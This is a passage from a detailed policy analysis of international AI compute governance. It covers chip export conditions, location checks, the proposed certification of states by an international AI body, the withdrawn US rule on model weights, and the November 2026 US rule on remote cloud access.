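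A supplier can stop selling to a customer that breaks the terms, but it has no easy way to recover chips it has already delivered. The penalties in the BIS guidelines are loss of approval, refusal of further chips or licences, and whatever else US law allows. The guidelines do not require an operator to return its chips or switch them off.

Belfield thinks the loss of future supplies is a serious threat, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and are therefore hard to stockpile. This is persuasive for a company that wants to stay at the frontier for a decade. It is much less so for a buyer that wants to complete one forbidden project. Suppose a buyer has 35,000 chips that are each only as fast as an H100, which understates a GB300. By the formula in MIRI's draft:

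35,000 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The cluster would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. Several governments have proposed or adopted extra scrutiny for runs of that size. An operator that accounts for its chips every six months could start and finish the run between two reports.

Chips that need regular permission to keep working, as in Aguirre's proposal, would solve much of this problem. In Belfield's version, a small extra processor slows or stops the chip unless an outside authority keeps renewing a digital certificate. Another option is to slow the connections between chips, as inspectors could require under MIRI's draft. Parties could sell these weaker versions to outsiders and keep the full versions.

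The published rules for the Emirates require neither feature. Belfield leaves both until the third stage because manufacturers still have to develop them and build them into new chips. Scher and colleagues also expect this to take years, though Aguirre is more optimistic. Until suppliers have installed and tested such a feature, they should treat every delivery as permanent.

### Checking where a chip is

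A location check asks less of the hardware. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Abu Dhabi. A reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. If someone has moved the chip to Beijing, about 6,000 kilometres away, the reply takes at least 40 milliseconds. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, which is thousands of times too short. The longer delay helps the proposal, since ordinary network delays would not hide a difference of tens of milliseconds.

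The method can show that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because a slow reply may be due to a busy network. It also depends on keeping the chip's secret key inside the chip. An owner who extracted the key could leave a cheap device in Abu Dhabi to answer the challenges and send the real chip elsewhere. Nobody seems to have settled whether a government that holds the chips could defeat the check.

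Officials still depend mainly on records, audits and visits. Neither the July rule nor the BIS guidelines require location checks. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require them for exported AI chips. Hancock reports that supporters want to add the bill to the annual defence act.

Even a perfect location check would not detect the remote rental that G42's critics fear. A chip in Abu Dhabi would pass the check even if a Chinese customer were using it over the network. Suppliers would also need to know who is using the chips.

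### Would a state that already has chips still join?

The answer depends on how the cost of the conditions compares with the cost of membership. In the earlier illustration, chips are worth $10 billion a year to an outside state and joining costs it $6 billion. Suppose that guards, audits and customer checks would cost it $1 billion.

| Choice | Value of chips | Yearly cost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
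| Stay out without chips | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Join | $10bn | $6bn | $4bn |
| Stay out and follow all the treaty's limits | $10bn | $6bn | $4bn |
| Stay out and accept security terms only | $10bn | $1bn | $9bn |

The third row roughly matches the Montreal exemption. A state gains nothing by choosing it over membership unless it has another reason not to join. Taiwan is the clearest example, since China would object to its becoming a party. The fourth row is closer to what the Emirates have. On these numbers, a state with that kind of offer would be $5 billion a year worse off if it joined than if it stayed out, and every outsider would ask for the same offer.

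Nuclear trade with India shows the risk of giving a state access without requiring it to join an agreement. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of the main exporters of nuclear technology, exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India put its civilian reactors under inspection, kept its weapons programme, and has still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exemption removed one of the main reasons to join, though it may have changed little because India had strong reasons to stay out anyway.

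Parties that wanted to sell to outsiders could limit this damage by holding buyers to the same restraint on AI training that they accept themselves. They could also make each approval temporary, as the United States did with G42, and renew it only while the buyer was moving towards accession. The buyer would have to believe the threat not to renew, which becomes harder as the parties' own companies fill its data centres, because shutting off the supply would then hurt those companies too.

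## Banning what controlled chips produce: the certification proposal and the US rule on model weights

A supplier can't easily recover chips it has delivered, but it may still be able to restrict what they produce. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol similarly required its parties to determine whether they could ban or restrict imports from non-parties of products made with the Annex A chemicals but not containing them. Circuit boards were one such product, because electronics factories cleaned them with a CFC solvent that then evaporated.

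In 1993 the parties decided, in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, that banning or restricting such imports was "not feasible" at that stage, and that the treaty's panel of technical experts should review the issue at regular intervals. No ban followed. The decision gives no reasons, but the main one was probably the difficulty of enforcement. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but a clean circuit board looks the same whatever solvent the factory used. A ban may also have seemed not worth the effort, since electronics makers were already giving up the solvent.

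AI chips raise the same problem twice, because a trained model contains no part of the chips that trained it, and a product designed with the model may contain no part of the model. A 2023 proposal would restrict trade in both the models and the products designed with them, while a US rule of January 2025 covered only model weights.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whole states. It would deal only with civilian AI, which leaves out systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Certification would work roughly as follows:

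1. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum safety standards.
2. A state that wants a certificate writes the standards into its own law. In one version it would require three kinds of licence: for any model above a set amount of training (10²⁴ operations, for example), for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips.
3. The state's own regulator applies the law. Developers describe each large training run in advance, including the data and hardware, and have the planned system evaluated for risks. Data centres turn away unlicensed customers and report the largest runs.
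4. The IAIO audits the state, checking both its laws and its ability to enforce them.
5. If the state passes, other certified states may trade with it in AI products and the inputs for making them.

The example threshold of 10²⁴ operations is also the level above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban all training. Under certification, a company with a licence could train far above that level, so a state would give up much less by joining. A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

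Trager and colleagues propose certifying states mainly to protect developers' secrets. International inspectors who examined the leading developers would learn how those developers train their models, and could leak that information. If national regulators inspect the developers instead, the IAIO needs to see much less. Belfield's proposed agency, by contrast, would send its own inspectors into data centres.

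The drawback is that a state's certificate is little guide to the safety of any particular model. A careless company in a certified state could sell its products abroad until an audit exposed its regulator's failings, and a careful company in an uncertified state could not qualify. The American programme for approving data centres is stronger on this point because it judges each operator.

The IAIO would also need some secret knowledge to keep its standards current. If a company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the threshold for a licence ought to fall, but the company's government might not want to reveal the method. Trager and colleagues note that regulators can estimate efficiency from a model's test scores and training compute without seeing the method. They also suggest that the IAIO could accept a state's recommendation without a technical explanation,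 although other governments would find that less convincing.

### How the two bans would spread

A certified state would ban the import or sale of relevant AI products unless every country in their supply chains was certified. It could also ban exports of chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified states. Trager and colleagues would consider making both bans a condition of certification, after some lead time. A state that continued this trade with uncertified states would then lose its certificate.

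Suppose Chile gets certified so that its software companies can keep selling in Europe. It then has to close its own market to AI products from uncertified states. If Peruvian companies sell mainly to Chile, Peru has a reason to apply too, and once it is certified, its other trading partners face the same pressure.

Governments usually hope that someone else will bear the cost of punishing an outsider, so punishments tend to be weak. Under this condition, every certified state would already have the bans in its law, and governments that wanted to avoid enforcing them would have to organise a change to the rules.

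Import bans would also make up for a weakness of chip bans. As noted earlier, chip bans can put less pressure on outsiders once a state that buys chips but makes none has joined. If that state also has to close its market to outsiders, they lose customers when it joins. The loss would be serious only if the members included some large buyers.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version would be harder to launch, since the founding states would need more political will. It could also unravel if a state with a large market left, because states that had joined to keep access to that market would have less reason to stay, and their departure could lead others to leave.

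Certification would probably be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient, because existing export controls also depend on other considerations, often geopolitical ones. This weakens the export side of the proposal for China, because the United States could keep blocking chip sales to China even after it was certified. China's reward for joining would then be mostly access to markets.

### Evidence from aviation, shipping and banking

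The proposal borrows from three existing systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. If American officials find that a state falls short of ICAO's standards, they can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states similarly, and other states' ports can turn away or detain the ships of a state that fails. Even a ship from a compliant state may face inspections and delays after calling at a non-compliant state's port, which is fairly close to a supply-chain rule. The Financial Action Task Force, which O'Keefe also took as a model, publishes "black" and "grey" lists of states with weak controls on money laundering.

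Trager and colleagues report that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Flying has become much safer, but jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts would have prevented many accidents even without audits. Compliance with the anti-money-laundering task force's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is better evidence that pressure on states changes their laws, but it doesn't show that criminals launder less money, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure.

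They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those with a trade component did much better. The successes were mainly treaties about trade and finance, so the study is weaker support for using trade to enforce a treaty about something else.

A state can recover from a bad audit, as Kyrgyzstan did. In 2016, ICAO found a serious safety problem in the country's aviation oversight. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, other countries donated courses, and ICAO later reported that Kyrgyzstan had resolved the problem. An IAIO that offered similar help would make certification more realistic for poor countries.

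Under all of these systems, officials can tell whom to turn away, because an airline has a known home state and a ship flies a flag. They would lack that advantage with AI, because most products carry no sign of which AI models helped to design them.

### A water pump at customs

Suppose states A and B are certified and state C is not. A imports electric water pumps from B. The pumps contain no chips or software from C, but an engineer in B used a model trained in C to improve the shape of their blades.

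Trager and colleagues recommend import standards under which any AI involved in developing a product must come from a certified state. Taken literally, such a standard would bar these pumps. But the customs officer in A has only the pumps, an invoice, a customs code and a certificate of origin, none of which shows that the model was used. The officer could ask the importer for a declaration, but the importer would have to ask the manufacturer, who would have to ask the makers of the motor, the seals and the casing. With 30 suppliers and ten engineers at each, the declaration would depend on the memory and honesty of 300 people, any of whom might have asked a model from C a question. Officials would rarely catch a false declaration unless somebody reported it.

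Customs could instead check only the countries in the supply chain. B is certified, so A admits its pumps, and B's regulator is responsible for keeping C's models out of B's design offices. This is much easier to administer, which is a good practical argument for certifying states. But an engineer in B can still use C's model over the network or run a downloaded copy, and B's regulator would have as much trouble finding out as A's customs officer.

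Checking countries is also too broad a test for goods that C makes itself. A would refuse C's pumps even if nobody had used AI to design them. If A tried to exempt such pumps, it would have to rely on declarations again, and by now few manufacturers could honestly sign one. The ban would be close to an embargo on C's manufactured goods. It would put pressure on C but be expensive for A's consumers, and governments would probably look for ways out of it.

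Trager and colleagues limit the rule to "relevant" AI products without settling which those are. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a similar choice over products containing CFCs, and drew up a list. An AI list could cover hosted models, software that runs a model, and devices with a model inside. Inspectors could examine these products, or at least require the seller to name the model. The list would leave out goods that AI only helped to design or make, such as a pump. The parties would lose some leverage by leaving these out, but they probably could not have used much of it.

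A short list would also be easier to defend at the World Trade Organization. As Trager and colleagues explain, a panel would weigh how important a measure's aim is, how much the measure contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative exists. They think AI restrictions could pass if effective and in line with an agreed international standard. But trade restrictions usually concern the finished product and only "arguably" extend to how it was made. A state that admitted one pump and refused an identical one because of how it was made would have a difficult case, particularly if its officials couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

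### The American control on model weights

BIS tried to control the model itself. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The classification covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the example figure in the certification proposal. The count included later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) but not collecting and preparing data.

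BIS used training compute because it considered compute a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because a control on smaller models would have come too late. Companies already stored the weights of those models all over the world, and foreign developers could supply similar ones.

Anyone sending controlled weights abroad needed a licence or an exception. Officials would normally approve licences for the 18 close allies and refuse them for everyone else. Companies based in the United States or an allied state could keep their weights in most other countries without a licence if they met certain security standards. BIS said the rule was strict because weights are easy to copy. A terrorist group that obtained them once might have the model's full abilities permanently, and nobody could easily stop it from passing the weights on.

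The rule did not apply to published weights. BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model, since nobody would have reason to steal them. The effective threshold would therefore have risen with each stronger published model. If the best one had taken 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model that took 3 × 10²⁶ would have been exempt.

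The most ambitious part of the rule covered weights produced in other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States already claimed authority over foreign-made chips if the factory used American technology. BIS extended this claim to weights by treating a data centre as a kind of factory, the controlled chips as its major components, and the weights as its direct product.

Suppose a Brazilian company had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips in São Paulo and kept the weights private. To send the weights to a partner in Indonesia, the company would have needed an American licence, which officials would have refused by default, even if neither the company nor the weights had ever been in the United States.

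The US rule was a "produced with" clause like the one the ozone parties gave up on, but it applied to exports instead of imports, which made it somewhat easier to enforce. A developer knows which chips it used and can classify its own model, whereas a customs officer has to work out how someone else's product was made. BIS also asked American cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer whose parent company was based outside the allied states wanted to train a model above the threshold. The cloud company was then to ask whether the weights would leave the country. A company that helped with an unlicensed export could itself have broken the law.

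Nobody had to comply, because the Commerce Department announced two days before the May 2025 deadline that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS removed the classification in the regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

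There is therefore no experience to show whether the control would have worked. It might have changed little for American developers, since BIS noted that they kept their most advanced weights closely guarded. It would have affected foreign developers more, because they would have needed US permission to move their own models. An AI agreement could adopt the same legal idea but have a joint authority issue the licences, which other governments would probably find easier to accept. The agreement would still need a way to prove which chips had trained a model.

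### Proving where a model came from

Developers can train similar models on American or Chinese chips, and the weights don't reliably show which were used, so an investigator has to look for evidence elsewhere.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training records | Which data and code led to these weights | Earlier training that the developer left out; whose chips did the work |
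| Chip registry | Who owns how many chips, and the most those chips could compute | What the chips did; rented or smuggled chips |
| Data-centre audit | Which large jobs ran at a site | Undeclared sites; work in other countries |
| Digital signature | That a file has not changed since someone vouched for it | Whether that person was right; unsigned copies |

An inspector can check training records by repeating part of the training. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with the data and code it used in between. The inspector then picks one stretch at random, repeats it on other chips, and checks that it leads from one saved copy to the next. The results will match only approximately, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. By the formula in MIRI's draft, 1,000 H100s could repeat a thousandth of a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 28 hours.

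A successful check would show how the developer trained the model, but not where. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally store a short fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors could later compare these fingerprints with the developer's records to connect the records to particular chips. Trager and colleagues cite Shavit's work to support their view that regulators could check which hardware a project had used. But the method requires chips with this feature and inspectors who can get to them, and a state outside an agreement would probably provide neither.

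A chip registry can set an upper limit on how much computation a company could have done with its own chips. Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s and releases a model six months after buying them. At half their peak 8-bit speed, the chips could have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in those six months, and would have needed more than three years to reach 10²⁶. If the model performs like others that took 10²⁶, the number of chips alone doesn't explain its performance. The company may have rented more chips, found a better algorithm, or learned from someone else's model, and the registry can't show which.

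Audits could settle some of these questions. Under the certification proposal, licensed data centres would track their chips and report customers who train large models. If the company had rented chips in a certified state, that state's regulator should have a record of it, but there might be no reliable record of chips rented in an uncertified state.

Outsiders hold most of the evidence about their own models, so parties would do better to make the seller provide it. Trager and colleagues describe how the Forest Stewardship Council does this for timber. Nobody can tell from a plank whether the logging was sustainable, so certified wood passes only between certified companies, each of which keeps records. Parties could likewise admit an AI product only if its seller could document the model's training from the beginning. A digital signature would then let buyers confirm that they had the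 same file the auditors approved. This would work reasonably well for a hosted service or a large software product, but it would not stop someone from downloading a model file without asking permission.

### Models made from other models

Documentation must also cover models built on earlier ones. In fine-tuning, a developer trains existing weights further, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. This may change every number in the file a little, so the old signature no longer matches. An investigator who has both files can often still tell that they are related, though the resemblance fades with further training.

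BIS let companies train a published model further without the result counting as a new, controlled model. The limit was 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations, or 25% of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 2.25 × 10²⁵. A company that added 2 × 10²⁵ operations to that model would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the main threshold but still exempt. If the company added 3 × 10²⁵ and kept the result private, the control would apply.

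BIS took the opposite approach to controlled weights from abroad. They stayed controlled however much further training they received, even if the developer did all of it on chips outside American control, whereas an exempt model could become controlled through enough new training. Both rules are workable, but they rest on different ideas of origin. Parties to an AI agreement would have to choose between them for a model that one company trained in an uncertified state and another fine-tuned in a certified one. If they treated the fine-tuned model as certified, outsiders could get their models accepted by finding a partner willing to do a little extra training.

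Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer sends a large number of questions to an existing model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains a new model (the student) to give similar ones. The student can have a different design and need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so comparing the two files would not reveal that one model was trained on the other's answers.

The student may also need very little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. For a student with 10 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of answers:

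6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations

The total is less than a ten-thousandth of the 4E091 threshold, and the run would not need permission even under MIRI's draft. The computing the teacher model used to produce the answers would probably not have counted under the US rule, which excluded the collection of training data. A student this small would not match a leading model at everything, but it might come close on the tasks its developer cared about.

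It is reasonable to say that the teacher's chips helped produce the student, but a law based on this reasoning would be hard to limit. The internet is full of text written by AI, so almost any new model learns something from older ones. Parties could set a limit, for example by covering only students whose developers deliberately collected many answers from one teacher, but they would need evidence of this to enforce it. Similar mistakes or turns of phrase in the two models might raise suspicion, but they could also come from text that both developers took from the internet.

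The company that hosts the teacher model has better evidence, because it can see when one customer, or a group of linked accounts, sends millions of systematic questions. The 2025 rule made no use of this evidence. BIS placed no new restrictions on hosted models, so that foreign users could benefit from them while the weights stayed secure. A foreign developer who could not get a licence for the weights could still have paid for the model's answers and trained a student model on them.

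## Cloud compute: the US remote-access rule of November 2026

A developer that can't buy AI chips may still be able to rent them. Until November 2026, sellers needed an American licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, but the same company could rent those chips in Malaysia or Singapore without one. An AI agreement that restricted chip sales to non-parties but not rentals would have the same gap.

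### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Malaysia, for example, the server stays in Malaysia. Similarly, BIS did not treat letting foreigners use a program over the network as an export, provided they could not download it or obtain its code. The same reasoning would leave remote use of a finished AI model uncontrolled.

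The opinion probably mattered little in 2009, since few rented computers were powerful enough to need an export licence. It mattered much more once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted AI chips. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the company is somewhere else. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this requirement was still in force. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to import H100s for its own data centre, but not to rent them from a Malaysian-owned data centre nearby.

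Members of Congress tried to close the gap by law. The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Michael Lawler, would let BIS require licences for remote access, whether or not any chip had left the United States. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026. In early December 2026, *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), listed the act among legislation still "on the way".

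### How much Chinese companies rented

*U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that BIS did not estimate how much compute restricted companies were renting. The best overall evidence is still ChinaTalk's estimate that remote access is one of the two largest sources of China's compute. Nvidia's behaviour also suggests that the business was large. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that, shortly before the rule, Nvidia imposed a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on the overseas partners that rent out its chips. The quota would have had little point unless Chinese customers were taking around half of the capacity at some partners.

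SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up inside China. This estimate measures smuggling rather than rental.

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed shows how large a single intermediary can become. Starting in 2023, it reportedly acquired $4.6–4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, including more than 136,000 AI chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). Other reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, so the total is uncertain. Even if each of the 136,000 chips were only as fast as an H100, their combined computing power would be nearly three times the basic cap that the AI Diffusion Rule set for all of Singapore.

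American investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. In November 2026 the US government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed over possible export control violations (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). A week later, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default.

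BIS's stated reason for listing the companies was a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. It did not say that they had diverted any (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed says its business was lawful, and investigations in the United States and Singapore are still open (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

Moving the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal all along, but renting them to Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia was legal until 19 November 2026. No one could tell the two apart from Nvidia's sales records, because both would begin with the same delivery to Southeast Asia. An investigator would have to count the chips at the site and find out who was using them. Smugglers could therefore plausibly explain large orders by saying the chips were for legal rental.

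### Who needs a licence now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to restricted companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The rule does not make renting compute an export. Officials will judge licence applications case by case.

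The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, including in Norway or Japan, if they serve companies from arms-embargoed countries. Some press accounts get this wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, describes the rule as covering data centres located in those countries.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and sellers can't avoid having knowledge by deliberately not asking. Sellers and data centre operators must also check whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

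A significant amount means more than 12,000,000 TPP. For the H100, which has a TPP of 15,832, that comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The number is smaller for newer chips. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts it at about 330 for Nvidia's B200, and it is roughly 200 for the GB300, the chip licensed for the Gulf. By the formula in MIRI's draft treaty, 758 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days but would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute at one site to train a model that the treaty would forbid, but not one of the largest models.

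Data centres count together if they are linked, which Morrison Foerster describes as sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data as a unified whole. The rule also covers indirect access, as when a reseller trains a model for a Chinese company. The only exempt use is commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shop's customers. In these examples the customer is always a Chinese company:

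| What it rents | Compute | Does the rule require a licence for the chips? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 H100s at one site in Norway | 7.9 million TPP | No |
| 500 H100s at each of two unlinked sites | 7.9 million TPP at each | No |
| 500 H100s at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s in Norway through a Singaporean reseller | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s in Norway for product recommendations | 15.8 million TPP | No, this use is exempt |
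| 1,000 H100s in Virginia | 15.8 million TPP | No, the chips have not left the country |

The last row shows a large gap. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The BIS rule does not cover the chips in such a data centre because it is based on the movement of chips, and these have not moved abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could cover them because it would control remote access.

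The rule covers chips that were already abroad. US export law counts a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and a year later offers 1,000 of them to a company from Shenzhen. The operator then needs a licence, although the original sale was legal and the chips stay in the same racks. An operator who bought the chips second-hand needs one too. Building the chips into a foreign-made system doesn't remove the requirement, because BIS removed the usual allowance for products with a small share of American content.

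Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which, as with the Gulf states, would affect only later deliveries.

BIS issued the rule without the usual advance notice, but it is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

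### The separate licence for five countries

The same regulation requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, so even a Malaysian university with no Chinese customers needs one. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

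Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are excluded from this licence requirement if the seller files reports. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exclusion applies only to this licence, so the American company would still need a licence under the remote-access control to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer.

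Customs data support BIS's concern about Malaysia and Indonesia. China records a server's country of origin, while Taiwan records the server's first destination. Nanos and colleagues find that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Ordinary servers account for part of the difference, but shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000–450,000 a unit, which suggests they were AI servers. This evidence concerns smuggling, the problem the five-country licence addresses. It does not cover Brazil, and Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises questions about how the countries were chosen.

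### Host states and a treaty

The United States can impose this rule without the host countries' consent because the data centres depend on American chips. BIS has also threatened hosts that tolerate evasion. It says it will watch for them, and lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export law among the possible consequences. The Montreal Protocol's first trade measures were also import restrictions, but its parties used them against states outside the treaty. BIS could use them against a friendly state that had not broken any promise.

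A treaty would work much better if the host states joined it. Their officials can enter a data centre, demand its customer records and prosecute an operator for lying. If a host stayed out, the parties could only threaten to withhold chips, and that threat would weaken if the host found another supplier.

Parties would also have to decide whose rentals to restrict. Copying the American rule would put more pressure on outsiders than MIRI's draft, which lets them rent monitored chips. But the rule would be a poor safety measure by itself, since it doesn't limit what a company from a party state may train.

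The headquarters test would have a different effect in a treaty. BIS has reason to treat it as evasion if a Chinese developer moves to Singapore to escape the American rule. But a developer that moved from a non-party to a party would come under the treaty's limits on training, which is roughly what the parties want. They would only have to make sure that the company had really moved, including its main operations.

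### Identifying the customer

These restrictions work only if cloud companies know who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finished the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, providers had to question some foreign customers. The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring checks on ownership.

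Those checks can be difficult. Suppose an Irish company wants to rent 2,000 H100s. It belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a group in Hong Kong, and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. The Irish registration papers alone might show neither owner. The data centre has to trace the company's ownership to the top, and if the company is a reseller, the data centre has to do the same for the reseller's customers.

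Banks already face this problem. Under the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, governments require banks to identify the people who ultimately own a corporate customer. Parties to an AI agreement could apply the same duty to cloud companies and answer one another's questions about who owns a company. Some shell companies would still evade these checks, as they do at banks.

The number of customers to check would at least be small. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, which is only an illustrative price, renting 758 of them for a year costs:

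758 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours ≈ $16.6 million

A provider can reasonably be expected to investigate a customer who spends that much. Students and small businesses would stay far below the threshold, and the provider would need only enough information about them to notice when several accounts belong to the same customer.

Splitting an order between providers is harder to detect. Five shell companies could rent a total of 3,500 H100s, 700 each from a different provider, and every provider would see a customer below the threshold. Training one model across five distant sites would be slow and might lead BIS to consider the sites linked, but running a finished model on them would be easy because each copy can work independently. A treaty could set up a confidential register where providers report large customers and their owners. The register would hold valuable commercial information, so companies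 would want strong guarantees about who could read it.

A treaty's threshold might also need to account for time. The American threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, which a provider can tell from the order. But the danger that most treaty proposals address depends on the total number of operations. By MIRI's formula, 10,000 H100s would perform fewer than 10²⁴ operations in a day, while 700 would perform more than 10²⁵ in six months. The order for 10,000 chips exceeds the American threshold many times over, but the order for 700 falls below it. Parties could use both measures, with the rate triggering checks and the total setting the legal limit.

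### What the rule costs

The rule disrupted the industry within weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia also warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

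BIS intended some of this disruption, since the rule is meant to end large unlicensed rentals to Chinese companies. The $12.58 billion also includes delays as well as cancellations, and an operator that finds another tenant will recover part of its loss. Buyers in the five countries who never served a Chinese customer have a better complaint, because they can't get servers they have already ordered. BIS required a licence for those servers, but suppliers reacted as if it had banned them. A treaty could avoid much of this by giving companies longer notice and approving low-risk data centres in advance.

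### Can anyone enforce it?

In the Megaspeed case, eighteen months passed between the request for Nvidia's records and the blacklisting, long enough for a customer with a few tens of thousands of chips to have trained several very large models. BIS will now have to judge licence applications from data centres around the world, as well as every relevant order from five countries, and Bureaucracy Times questions whether BIS has the capacity.

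The rule spares BIS from having to inspect every site, because chip sellers and cloud companies must do the first checks. A company that fails to ask obvious questions risks losing its supply of chips. This should work fairly well for large providers, which have lawyers and plan to keep buying chips, but it is less likely to stop a small reseller set up for one deal.

### Where the customers might go

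A Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by switching from an American provider to a Malaysian or Emirati one that uses Nvidia chips, because the rule also covers chips held by foreign companies. A provider with Huawei chips could offer a way to avoid it, but Huawei has few to spare. This limits the problem of developers switching to non-US providers for now, but the problem would become serious if Chinese chip makers began to supply data centres abroad on a large scale.

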